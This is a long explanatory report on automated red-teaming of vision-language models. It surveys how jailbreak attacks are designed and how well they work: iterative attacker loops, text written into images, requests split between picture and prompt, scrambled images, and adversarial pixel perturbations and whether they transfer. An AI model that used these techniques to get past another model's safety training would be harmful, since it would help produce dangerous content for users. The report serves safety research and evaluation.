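# Automated red-teaming of vision-language models: how the attacks are designed and how they compare with manual methods

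## What is automated red-teaming of a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave unsafely to find its weaknesses. In automated red-teaming, other AI models do most of this work. They create images and questions, send them to the model under test, and use its answers to create better ones. Developers use it to try to find failures before users do. The practice and most of its vocabulary come from similar tests on text-only language models.

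### How a VLM takes in a picture

Most VLMs start from a trained language model, which works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. To add images, developers attach an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors, and train a connector that maps those vectors into the space the language model already uses for words. The language model then receives the picture's vectors in the same sequence as the user's question. Training the connector can take little compute. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MiniGPT-4, an early VLM whose developers used an existing encoder and language model and trained only a single linear layer between them, which took about ten hours on four graphics processors.

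Some newer designs drop the separate encoder. Chameleon, for instance, converts images into discrete tokens like those used for text, and its developers trained one network from scratch on both kinds.

Bordes and colleagues also count image generators such as Stable Diffusion as VLMs. Red-teaming these generators is different because the harmful output is a picture, which the judge has to inspect, and the attack is usually text alone. The targets in this report read images and reply in words, though an attacker may use an image generator to make pictures for the attack.

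### Why safety training on text may not cover images

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests largely through text examples. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that mainstream methods for connecting the image encoder added no safety training, so a VLM's safety came mostly from its language model. They collected 20,531 harmful pictures, had a model caption each one, and asked three open VLMs to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic response for 87% of the captions about guns but only 6% of the gun pictures. Its underlying language model scored 86% on the same captions, so adding images had left the text safety intact, but that safety didn't extend to pictures. However, describing a photograph of a gun is a fairly mild failure, and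 these models are old.

Newer models also refuse fewer harmful requests when part of the request is an image. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 972 harmful requests in two versions, one in text only and one that combines text with an image. Refusals fell from 83% with text only to 57% with the image for GPT-5.4-mini, from 69% to 47% for Gemini-3-Flash, and from 82% to 50% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Two AI judges found the same intent in at least 97% of the harmful pairs, which suggests that the image versions were not just vaguer.

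Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside four open models. They found a direction in the models' internal vectors along which refused text requests differ from harmless ones. When they pushed harmless image-and-text inputs far enough along that direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. Equally large pushes in other directions produced refusals at most 18% of the time. So the refusal mechanism still works when a picture is present, but harmful inputs with images often fail to trigger it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) likewise reports that refusal directions learned from text carry over to images, though how well depends on the model and the layer.

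Whether a VLM refuses a request seems to depend mainly on harmful words, either typed or legible in the picture. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs with different combinations of image and request. When the typed request was openly harmful, five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the image. When the typed request neutrally asked for the steps of the activity shown, refusal of harmful pictures ranged from 10% to 93% across models. When the image instead contained the harmful request as written words, refusal rose to between 61% and 100%. They also found 48 to 130 neurons per model that drive refusal of harmful text, but only zero to nine that do so for harmful images.

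This probably explains why the studies look inconsistent at first. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that even a blank image can make a VLM answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. That no longer holds for most of the ten models, for which adding a blank image to an openly harmful request changed little. Moving the harmful part of the request from the typed text into the image still lowers refusals.

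VLMs can also fail in ways that no filter for harmful words or harmful pictures would catch. If a user sends a photograph of a red traffic light and asks "Can I cross now?", the picture and the question are both harmless, but "yes" is a dangerous answer. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built 60 pairs of images around cases like this and asked three VLMs whether each combination was safe. In 78 cases, a model judged an unsafe combination safe. In 61 of those, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red, so better perception wouldn't have helped much.

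### The attack loop

The model under test is the target. A jailbreak is an input that gets the target to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker model writes or plans the inputs, and the judge, which can be a model or a person, decides whether the target's answer is harmful. A strategy is a general way of attacking, and a test case is one input made from it, here usually an image with a text prompt.

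Suppose the developer wants to test "a request the model should refuse". A typical run goes like this:

1. Choose a harm. The developer picks a category of forbidden behaviour and a specific request within it.
2. Write a test case. The attacker model picks a strategy, say splitting the request between picture and text, and produces a text prompt and a description of the image. An image generator or a drawing program makes the picture.
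3. Send both to the target and keep the answer.
4. Pass the answer to the judge.
5. Revise. If the target refused, the attacker model receives the refusal and the judge's verdict, then rewrites the text, changes the picture or switches strategy. The new test case goes back to step 3.
6. Record the attempts, including the failed ones, so that the developer can reproduce the failure and fix it.

The run needs a stopping rule. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker stops at the first success or when it reaches a maximum number of queries, and returns its most harmful attempt. That maximum, the query budget, is the number of attempts the attacker may make for each harmful request. Researchers usually summarise many runs as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of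 attacks or of harmful requests that the judge counts as successful. The rate depends a good deal on which of those two units is used.

The loop above is a black-box attack because it needs only the target's answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) adds a grey-box setting between the two, where the attacker gets partial signals such as the probabilities of individual output tokens. White-box methods can still matter for closed models, because an attacker can compute an input on an open model and then try it on a closed one. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for.

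### From generated questions to image datasets

The loop goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which one language model wrote questions for another. The target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also served as the attacker, and a smaller classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. In the simplest version, Gopher received a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions. It produced half a million without anyone writing one by hand, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

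They then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. For a question x and the chatbot's reply y, the attacker received a reward of −log(1 − r(x, y)), where r(x, y) is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward rises steeply as that probability approaches 1. An attacker trained on this reward alone tends to repeat one successful question, so the training also penalised it for drifting from its starting behaviour. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, partly because the attacker kept reusing one successful trick. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the questions, for example in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

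Perez and colleagues also compared their questions with 2,598 that paid people had written to provoke chatbots. With a stronger penalty, the trained attacker's questions were about as difficult for the target and as varied as the human ones. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers and 2.3% for the untrained one. The team concluded that manual and automatic testing were complementary. They write that developers can use the failures to block certain phrases, delete the training data the chatbot was quoting, add an example of good behaviour to its prompt, or train it away from the harmful reply.

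A fixed test for VLMs came before most of the automated attackers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) released RTVLM, a dataset of 10,200 image-question pairs in 12 subtasks, in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*. People wrote some of the questions, GPT-4 wrote the rest from human examples, and a manual check followed.

| Aspect | Pairs | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 2,200 | Whether misleading text or pictures lead to a wrong answer |
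| Privacy | 1,000 | Whether the model gives out personal information about people in photographs |
| Safety | 5,000 | Handling of CAPTCHAs, hateful or criminal content, sensitive political and racial scenes, and jailbreak text inside an image |
| Fairness | 2,000 | Whether a résumé written from a face varies with race or gender |

Much of this red-teaming isn't jailbreaking in the usual sense. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses "jailbreaking" only for attacks that elicit unauthorised outputs, not misleading ones, and the whole faithfulness part of RTVLM concerns misleading outputs.

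GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, graded most answers out of 10, and the text-only GPT-4 graded the fairness task. GPT-4V's own answers averaged 7.94. Among the open models, LLaVA-v1.6-34B had the highest average, 6.89, and Fuyu-8B had the lowest, 4.08. Despite its higher average, LLaVA-v1.6-34B scored only 5.32 on the jailbreak items, below the 7.14 of the much smaller LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

GPT-4V graded its own answers, which may have biased the scores. As a check, two human annotators rescored 100 examples, and Li and colleagues sorted all the scores into a low and a high half before comparing them. Agreement between the annotators and GPT-4V was between 0.81 and 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 at perfect agreement. The annotators also ranked GPT-4V first, at 8.18 against 7.35 for the best open model they rescored, so its top ranking seems sound, at least on that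 small sample.

RTVLM is a fixed set of questions, with no attacker to adapt them to the target's answers. This makes models easy to compare, but it also makes the test easy to train for. Li and colleagues deliberately trained LLaVA-v1.5 on 1,600 of the examples to repair its weaknesses, which raised its score on the 100 held-out examples from 6.27 to 6.88. A better score on a fixed set doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who rewords the question after each refusal. Researchers built automated pipelines for VLMs to address that problem, with early attempts such as Arondight in 2024.

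### Two meanings of "manual"

Papers in this field often report that an automated attacker beats "manual" methods, and they use the word for two quite different things.

In one sense, an automated attack is a fixed method that researchers design by hand and then apply by program. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls these template-based attacks. A template might wrap any request in a fictional persona or disguise it as a coding task. Zhao and colleagues mean this kind of attack when they complain that earlier work relied on "handcrafted tricks". Once the method has been designed, a script can apply it to thousands of requests without anyone having to read the refusals.

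The other is a human red-teamer, a person who writes attacks on a model. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 such attacks on Anthropic's text-only models. The RTVLM paper uses "manual red teaming" to mean that people write the test cases themselves.

After a refusal, a person can read the model's answer, guess what went wrong and try something else, while a fixed template stays the same. Showing that an automated attacker outperforms a set of templates therefore gives little evidence of how it would compare with a skilled person given the same number of attempts.

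## How does attacking with images differ from attacking with text alone?

Automated attackers for VLMs borrow most of their methods from attackers built for text-only language models. Besides writing a prompt, an attacker that uses images has to decide what the image should contain, produce it, and make sure that it still fits the prompt.

### Three text-only attackers

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced the simplest text attacker, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR runs the loop from the previous section with text alone. After each failure, the attacker model briefly assesses what to improve and rewrites its prompt. The attacker's context includes the whole history, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

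For each harmful request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel with at most three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. PAIR often needed fewer than twenty. GCG, a white-box method that uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the prompt, took about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests with the open model Vicuna-13B, 48% with GPT-4 and none with Claude 2, all of which are now several generations old.

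*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR's single line of rewriting into a tree. In its method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker writes several variations of each current prompt, and an evaluator model removes those that look unlikely to work. The rest go to the target, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts are kept for the next round. PAIR is the special case of TAP with no branching or pruning.

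In TAP, writing several variations per round mainly raises the success rate, and pruning mainly reduces the number of queries. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but only 48% when the attacker wrote a single variation per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Newer work still builds on this design. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as a beam search, a standard method that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

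*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a library of what has worked before, while PAIR and TAP start from scratch on every new request. It defines a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. To find strategies, the system takes two logged attempts with different scores and has a model describe what the higher-scoring prompt did differently. It stores that description in the library under the target's answer to the lower-scoring prompt.

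When the target later gives a similar answer to a new request, the attacker looks up the strategies filed under the most similar past answers and picks those that raised the score most. If the library holds only strategies that failed, the attacker is told to avoid them and invent something else. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 88.5% on a late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and 93.4% after adding seven strategies from published papers to the library.

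### What a picture adds to the attacker's job

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) gives the fullest account of what changes when attacks use images. It describes an automated attacker for VLMs in which one model, the orchestrator, plans strategies and arranges them in a tree. Another model, the actuator, turns each strategy into a picture and a prompt using 11 image tools. In an appendix, *TreeTeaming* argues that red-teaming a VLM is fundamentally different from red-teaming a language model. Li, Li and Shao have a reason to stress the differences, because they are responding to the suspicion that their method is a straightforward extension of text attackers. Most of the differences they list are real, but some have little to do with images.

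The clearest difference is that an attacker using images can split the harmful intent between the image and the prompt, whereas a text attack has to put everything in the prompt. The image can carry the harmful content while the prompt supplies a harmless context, or the other way round. The attacker therefore has to choose how to divide the intent as well as how to word the prompt, and the developer has to defend how the model understands the image, how it understands the text, and how it combines them.

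An attacker who uses images also has to make them. A text strategy such as "present the request as fiction" takes one model call to carry out, but an image strategy may need several steps of generating, editing and combining images, and a mistake at any step can spoil the test case. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing Qwen2.5-72B with the stronger Qwen3-Max in the orchestrator and actuator roles. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, the stronger orchestrator raised the share of successful requests by 4.2 percentage points, and the stronger actuator raised it by 8.8. The actuator writes the prompt as well as making the images, so not all of its gain comes from better images.

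The attacker then has to check that the picture and prompt still express the strategy. An image generator may leave out the object the strategy depends on, or the prompt may openly state what the picture was meant to convey. TreeTeaming uses a small VLM to check whether the picture, prompt and strategy match. Adding this check raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 78.8% to 87.6%. The test cases it rejected had succeeded only 14.6% of the time, so part of the improvement may come from leaving weak cases out of the count.

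A human annotator reviewed 200 of the test cases and found that 27 didn't carry out their strategy. The checker had let 15 of those 27 through, but it had wrongly rejected only three of the 173 good ones.

The appendix also contrasts TreeTeaming's tree with TAP's. Each node in TAP's tree is a particular wording, while TreeTeaming's nodes are strategies or groups of strategies. This difference isn't specific to images, since AutoDAN-Turbo already searched over strategies in text. TreeTeaming's experiments also suggest that text methods carry over to image attacks better than the appendix implies. Keeping the image tools but replacing the tree with a flat list of strategies, as in AutoDAN-Turbo, reduced success on Qwen2.5-VL-32B only from 96.4% to 94.8%. On GPT-4o, success fell further, from 87.6% to 71.8%.

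### Writing the request into the picture

Image attacks differ mainly in where they put the harmful meaning. Typographic attacks, requests split between picture and text, transformed images and attacks based on visual exclusivity all work with black-box access, while adversarial perturbations need white-box access to at least one model.

A typographic attack puts the words of the request into the image and leaves the typed prompt harmless. FigStep, one of the best-known examples, uses the typed prompt to ask the model to respond to the text in the image. This can work because developers train refusals mostly on typed text, and because a filter that checks only the typed prompt detects nothing harmful. However, legible harmful words in the image often trigger a refusal, as the previous section described.

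The legibility of text in an image strongly affects how often models answer harmful requests. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, a study from Westlake University, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) wrapped 770 harmful requests in a role-play template and rendered them as images at nine levels of sharpness. At the lowest sharpness, the models couldn't read the text, so they couldn't act on it. At the highest, they read it almost perfectly and gave relatively few harmful answers. At some intermediate levels, they could still read most of the text but refused much less often.

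Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers when the requests arrived as typed text. When they arrived as images at the sharpness where it did worst, it answered 42.9% of them harmfully, while still transcribing 92% of the characters correctly. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 12.7% to 32.5%. These figures describe the worst level for each model, so a user who uploads a slightly blurry screenshot shouldn't expect similar rates. The template also contributes a lot. Qwen3-VL's worst-case rate was 67.4% with it and 11.7% without it. Sharp images without the template had a rate of only 3.1%, so poor legibility has some effect by itself.

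Song and colleagues attribute this to "cognitive overload", in which the model uses so much of its processing to work out the letters that its check for harm suffers. They have some evidence that hard-to-read images delay the recognition of harm. For each layer of the model, they trained a simple classifier to detect harmful text from the internal vectors, then applied it to images. The classifiers recognised sharp harmful images in the early layers but hard-to-read ones only in later layers. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that blurry images get less computation because they are smaller. Padding the hard-to-read images to the size of the sharp ones hardly changed the success rate.

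The proposed defence fits the overload hypothesis but doesn't prove it. It makes the model transcribe the text first, then judge whether the transcription is harmful, and only then answer. This cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 67.4% to 4%, but roughly doubled the length of the output. The defence also explicitly tells the model to refuse if it finds harm, which would probably help whatever the cause, so overload remains a plausible guess. The more practical finding is that a model that can read a harmful request in an image won't necessarily refuse it.

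### Splitting or scrambling the request

An attacker can also split a harmful request between the image and the text so that neither looks harmful alone. For example, the picture might show the object of the request while the prompt asks an ordinary question about "this". A filter that checks the two inputs separately has little to detect, and the model can recognize the harm only by combining them. As in the traffic-light example, a model can understand each part and still miss the danger of the combination.

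Other attacks keep the whole request in the image but transform the image, so the target has to restore it before answering. Published methods rotate or mirror the image, or shuffle its pieces. This makes the request hard for a filter to recognise and occupies the target with a puzzle that looks harmless.

These attacks work only if the target can solve the puzzle. Li and colleagues found that MML, a method of this kind, succeeded on 97.8% of requests with GPT-4o but on none with the much weaker LLaVA-1.5. They attribute the failures to weak visual reasoning. A weak model may therefore resist an attack only because it can't decode the picture, and it could become easier to attack as its vision improves. An automated attacker also needs to choose strategies that suit its target's abilities.

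### When the harm is in the picture itself

In all of these attacks, the attacker could in principle write the harmful request as text. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, call the image in such attacks a "wrapper", and contrast this with cases where the image is the "basis" of the harm. Suppose a user uploads a technical drawing of something the model shouldn't help anyone build, and asks how the parts fit together. The question is innocent and the drawing contains no hidden message. The model can give a harmful answer only by working out from the drawing how the parts relate.

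They call this visual exclusivity, and define it by three conditions on the picture, the question and the harmful goal:

1. Text insufficiency: a text-only model almost never reaches the goal from the question alone, however the attacker rewords it.
2. Visual sufficiency: a capable VLM that gets both the picture and the question can reach the goal, with a success rate well above zero.
3. Non-textual irreducibility: a text-only model still almost never reaches the goal when it also gets a written description of the picture, up to 512 tokens long.

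The third condition excludes typographic attacks, because reading out the text in the image would reveal the request. A labelled diagram can still qualify if the answer depends on how the labelled parts relate and not just on their names. The condition also explains why common defences may miss such cases. Text-extraction software finds no harmful request, a caption leaves out the structural detail that matters, and removing noise has no effect on a clean picture.

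However, this definition depends on the describer, the text-only model and the chosen limit of 512 tokens, as well as on the picture. A longer description, or one written by a better model, might replace a picture that no short description can. The basic idea isn't entirely new. Zhang and colleagues note that HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, already included cases that needed visual reasoning, but it didn't require that a description be unable to replace the picture.

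The MM-Plan paper tests requests in which the image supplies the harmful content, using 440 cases in 15 harm categories with real images such as circuit diagrams and floor plans. Sending one of these images with a direct request rarely worked on the strongest models. It succeeded in 0.6% of cases with GPT-5, 8.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 27.2% for the small open model InternVL3-8B. Some of the failures may be due to poor diagram reading rather than refusals. The paper's higher success rates come from MM-Plan, an attacker that plans a whole conversation around the image.

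### Adversarial perturbations and the dispute over transfer

The remaining family of attacks uses adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes to an image's pixels that change how a model responds. The attacker chooses a target output and uses gradients to adjust the pixels until the model is likely to produce it. The image can still look ordinary to a person.

This works well on small open models. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that a team at Florida International University nearly doubled the number of harmful responses with one such method, JaiLIP, in tests that included the open VLM BLIP-2. One reason is that an attacker can adjust a picture in far more ways than a prompt. The number of 20-token strings GCG can choose from has about a hundred digits, while the number of possible 512-by-512 colour images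 has nearly two million digits.

To attack a closed model this way, the attacker has to compute the image on an open model and hope that it transfers. Text jailbreaks had transferred between models, and so had perturbed images aimed at image classifiers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) expected the same of VLMs and tested more than 40 open ones. They paired harmful prompts with harmful, helpful responses, then adjusted a single image to make those responses as likely as possible by minimising −Σ log p(response | prompt, image), summed over all the pairs and all the models under attack.

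Computing an image against a single VLM always produced a jailbreak for that model, usually within 500 steps, but the image had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image computed against eight VLMs at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When four VLMs started from the same components and differed only in some additional training data, an image made for one raised the harmful-and-helpful score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Even training the same model for three passes through the data instead of one weakened the effect, bringing the score down to about 40%, not far above that model's normal 30%. Attacking eight close relatives of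 a target together produced strong transfer to it, but an outsider has no such relatives of a closed commercial model. The team states that its failures don't show that transfer attacks are impossible.

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) seems to report the opposite. It describes adversarial images that transfer "broadly to unseen VLMs" and a success rate of 52.8% on commercial models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If a perturbed image alone achieved that, it would overturn the earlier result.

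However, the 52.8% is for three attacks used together: a text prompt that hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, a string of text that misleads the content filters around commercial models, and the image. Yang and colleagues tested the image alone only on six open models, where it raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 59.6%. They had computed the image using the encoder of MiniGPT-4, one of the six. Without MiniGPT-4, the average still rises from 14.5% to 53.5%.

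The effect was much smaller on Llama-3.2-11B, where the image raised success from 10% to 17.5%. The text prompt alone reached 57.5% on that model, the same as the full combination, so the image seems to have added nothing there. It is therefore risky to credit the image with much of the success on commercial models. The paper also reports 44.3% on nine unseen models for an image made on LLaVA-1.6, but that figure appears to be for the combined attack.

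The two teams also computed their images differently. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized theirs through the entire model to produce particular harmful responses. Yang and colleagues used only the image encoder and the connector, and adjusted the image until its vectors resembled those of a written malicious instruction. They think these images transfer between models because many VLMs represent images in similar ways. That explanation is incomplete, because Schaeffer and colleagues saw no transfer even between models with the same encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 study mostly attacked a family of research models built to vary one component at a time, while Yang and colleagues later attacked six separately developed models. Any of these differences could affect transfer, and no one has yet tested both kinds of image on the same set of models.

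In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of when attacks should transfer between models. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation of that input. In a simple network f(x) = w·φ(x), φ turns the input into internal vectors and w computes the answer from them. A second network can have representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The Qs cancel, so the two networks give the same answer to every input, and an attack that changes x harms both equally.

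An attack that adds δ to the internal vectors changes the first network's answer by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which is generally a different amount. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change for the first network, the effect on the second averages to zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, which is common in mid-sized language models, that is just over 1%.

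Pixels are also inputs, so this doesn't immediately explain why image jailbreaks fail. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input to the language model inside a VLM, while a picture acts more like a direct change to the model's internal vectors. This is the weakest step in the argument because it rests partly on analogy, but their experiments support it. They computed text strings against pairs of VLMs and tried them on 14 others, where the success rate ranged from zero to 100%. They also got image jailbreaks to transfer, but only between VLMs whose internal vectors for images had a closely matching geometry. This might reconcile the two sides if the models in the Multi-Faceted Attack test match closely enough, but Yang and colleagues don't report measuring this.

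A more recent attack suggests that how the image is computed also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues had guessed that an unconstrained image fits the quirks of the model it was made on. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces UltraBreak, which constrains the image by varying it at random during the computation and penalising fine pixel noise. UltraBreak also rewards responses with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. Cui, Li and colleagues report that images computed on a single open model transfer better than those from earlier gradient-based attacks.

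The tests covered six open models and three small commercial ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The results are good evidence that image jailbreaks can sometimes transfer between models, though the largest commercial models weren't tested. The constraints push the image towards recognisable structures such as letters and shapes. The images may therefore transfer partly because the target model can read them, which would make them more like typographic attacks than invisible noise.

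## How does an automated attacker write a test case and learn from a refusal?

An attacker without access to any model's weights has to learn from the target's answers. Among the early automated attackers for VLMs, one reduced a refusal to a number, another had the attacker model read it, and a later one sorted refusals into types, with a stored instruction for each.

### Training the attacker on a score

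*Arondight* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that makes its pictures and prompts separately. GPT-4 drew the pictures using the image generator DALL·E 2. Because GPT-4 declined to draw openly harmful scenes, the system first reworded each description to lower its score on a toxicity detector while keeping its meaning, then put it into a human-written template. This rewording needs no queries to the target. GPT-4 was also one of the ten targets, so in that test the same product drew the picture and answered the question about it.

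A language model wrote the prompts, and reinforcement learning steered it. To keep the attacker from reusing one successful trick, as Perez and colleagues' did, Arondight's reward has extra terms for variety. For a prompt x, a picture I and the target's answer y, the attacker tries to maximise

φ(y) − β·KL − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁S₁(x) + λ₂S₂(x) + λ₃ cos(I, x)

Here φ(y) is the toxicity of the answer, and the KL term penalises drift from the attacker's starting behaviour, as in the earlier text work. The term −log π(x) is large when the attacker assigned x a low probability, so it rewards unusual wording. S₁ and S₂ are negative similarities between x and other prompts, one based on sentence meaning and the other on word vectors. The last term rewards a prompt whose vector lies close to the picture's, but the system then combines pictures and prompts at random, which probably weakens this reward.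 The λs and β weight the terms.

The prompts did become more varied. On a scale where 0 means all prompts have the same meaning, Arondight's scored 0.58, compared with 0.24 for another red-team language model and 0.06 for FigStep. However, Liu and colleagues measured variety with the same two similarity scores they had trained the attacker to lower, and they didn't test whether variety raised the success rate.

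A refusal affects this attacker only by lowering its reward. The attacker doesn't take the refusal as input, and the system doesn't repair the failed test case. In "one-shot" mode, the attacker sends each picture and prompt to the target as a single query. In "few-shot" mode, it sends three linked questions.

Liu and colleagues tested 1,400 questions, 100 for each of fourteen scenarios that OpenAI prohibited, and made 14,000 image-and-text samples from them. In one-shot mode, an average of 84.5% of queries drew toxic text from versions of GPT-4 from before March 2024. Few-shot mode raised this to 87.2%. The one-shot rate on the open model Qwen-VL was 56.4%.

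They counted successes generously. They ran each query ten times, and their formula scores a query by its most toxic response. They took the highest of three success rates, two from toxicity detectors and one from human raters. Five of the fourteen scenarios cover economic harm, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, with example questions as mild as how to treat depression. The average success rate on GPT-4 was 95.4% for these five scenarios and 78.4% for the other nine. The rate for adult content was only 35%.

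The pictures seem to account for most of the attack's success. When Liu and colleagues kept the toxic pictures but replaced the attacker's prompts with safe ones, 63% of queries to GPT-4 still succeeded. When they kept the attacker's prompts but used ordinary photographs, 34.2% succeeded, about the same as the 33.5% for a collection of text-only jailbreaks. Privacy was the only category where ordinary photographs worked better than toxic ones (56% against 44%). The paper slightly overstates both drops because it subtracts these one-shot results from the few-shot average of 87.2%. Measured against the one-shot average, replacing the prompts lowers the success rate by 21.5 percentage points and replacing the pictures lowers it by 50.3.

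### Letting the attacker read the refusal

*IDEATOR* (2024) describes an attacker that needs no training. A VLM serves as the attacker, and a diffusion model generates the images from text descriptions. The main experiments used MiniGPT-4 as the attacker and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as the image generator.

In the first round, the attacker receives only the harmful request and writes a text prompt and a picture description. The generator draws the picture, and the target receives it with the prompt. If the attack fails, the attacker receives the target's reply and the picture from that attempt. It then writes a short analysis of what went wrong, a new prompt and a new picture description. The target receives only the current picture and prompt, so it can't detect that the request is a repeat.

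This is close to PAIR, the text attacker from the previous section, with a picture added. Because the attacker is itself a VLM, it can check its own picture and detect, for example, that the generator left something out. The attacker also must not refuse to write attacks. MiniGPT-4 runs on the language model Vicuna, which IDEATOR uses because Llama models often refused. IDEATOR describes a trade-off in which the models that agree to attack tend to be weaker and capable models tend to have better safety training.

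IDEATOR also attacks the same request several times, starting from scratch each time. The main setting allows seven starts with three rounds each, or at most 21 attempts per request. It succeeded against MiniGPT-4 on 94 of 100 harmful requests, and a successful attack took 5.34 queries on average. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted only those that were both relevant and actionable, a stricter standard than a toxicity detector's.

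MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, though. It gave harmful answers to 35% of the requests with no attack at all, and the attacker and the target were the same model. The transfer results are more informative. The team sent the picture-and-prompt pairs made on MiniGPT-4 to three other VLMs without changing them:

| Target | No attack | IDEATOR's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7% | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | 12% | 88% |
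| Chameleon | 16% | 75% |

Chameleon has no separate image encoder, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular design. Readable pictures and ordinary sentences transfer between models here far more easily than most adversarial perturbations do. However, all four models were weak by later standards.

The attack succeeded on 94% of requests when it combined pictures and text, compared with 85% for pictures alone and 86% for text alone. The target tended to refuse text attacks about crime, while picture attacks did worse on hate speech and self-harm. Combining them therefore helps partly because each covers topics where the other is weak. By contrast, pictures mattered much more than prompts in Arondight's results, but the two studies used different targets and separated the parts differently.

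### Does revising help more than starting again?

Revising a test case gives the attacker another attempt, which raises the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from the refusal. To show that feedback helps, revised test cases must therefore succeed more often than new ones. *IDEATOR* doesn't discuss this comparison, but its results allow it. The table gives the share of the 100 requests that succeeded against MiniGPT-4. "Two rounds" means a first attempt and one revision.

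| | 1 start | 3 starts | 5 starts | 7 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| Two rounds | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| Three rounds | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

An attacker with three attempts succeeds on 68% of requests if it starts once and revises twice, and on 64% if it starts three times and never revises. The difference of four requests out of 100 is too small to mean much. Seven fresh starts without revision reach 85%, more than the 80% from three starts of three rounds each, which allow up to nine attempts. Most of the rise from 45% to 94% therefore seems to come from trying more often. Reading the refusal does no harm and may help a little, but on this evidence it isn't clearly better than ignoring the refusal and trying something new.

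One reason may be that MiniGPT-4 is bad at critiquing its own failed attempts. A stronger attacker might learn more from a refusal, and a target with better safety training might give it more to learn from. The IDEATOR study did not include the same comparison with such models.

Fresh starts also produce different kinds of attack, which makes a defence aimed at one kind of picture less effective. AdaShield-S, a defence built to catch pictures with harmful text or objects arranged in them, cut FigStep's success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 69% to 37% of requests, but IDEATOR's only from 94% to 84%.

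### Turning the attacks into a benchmark

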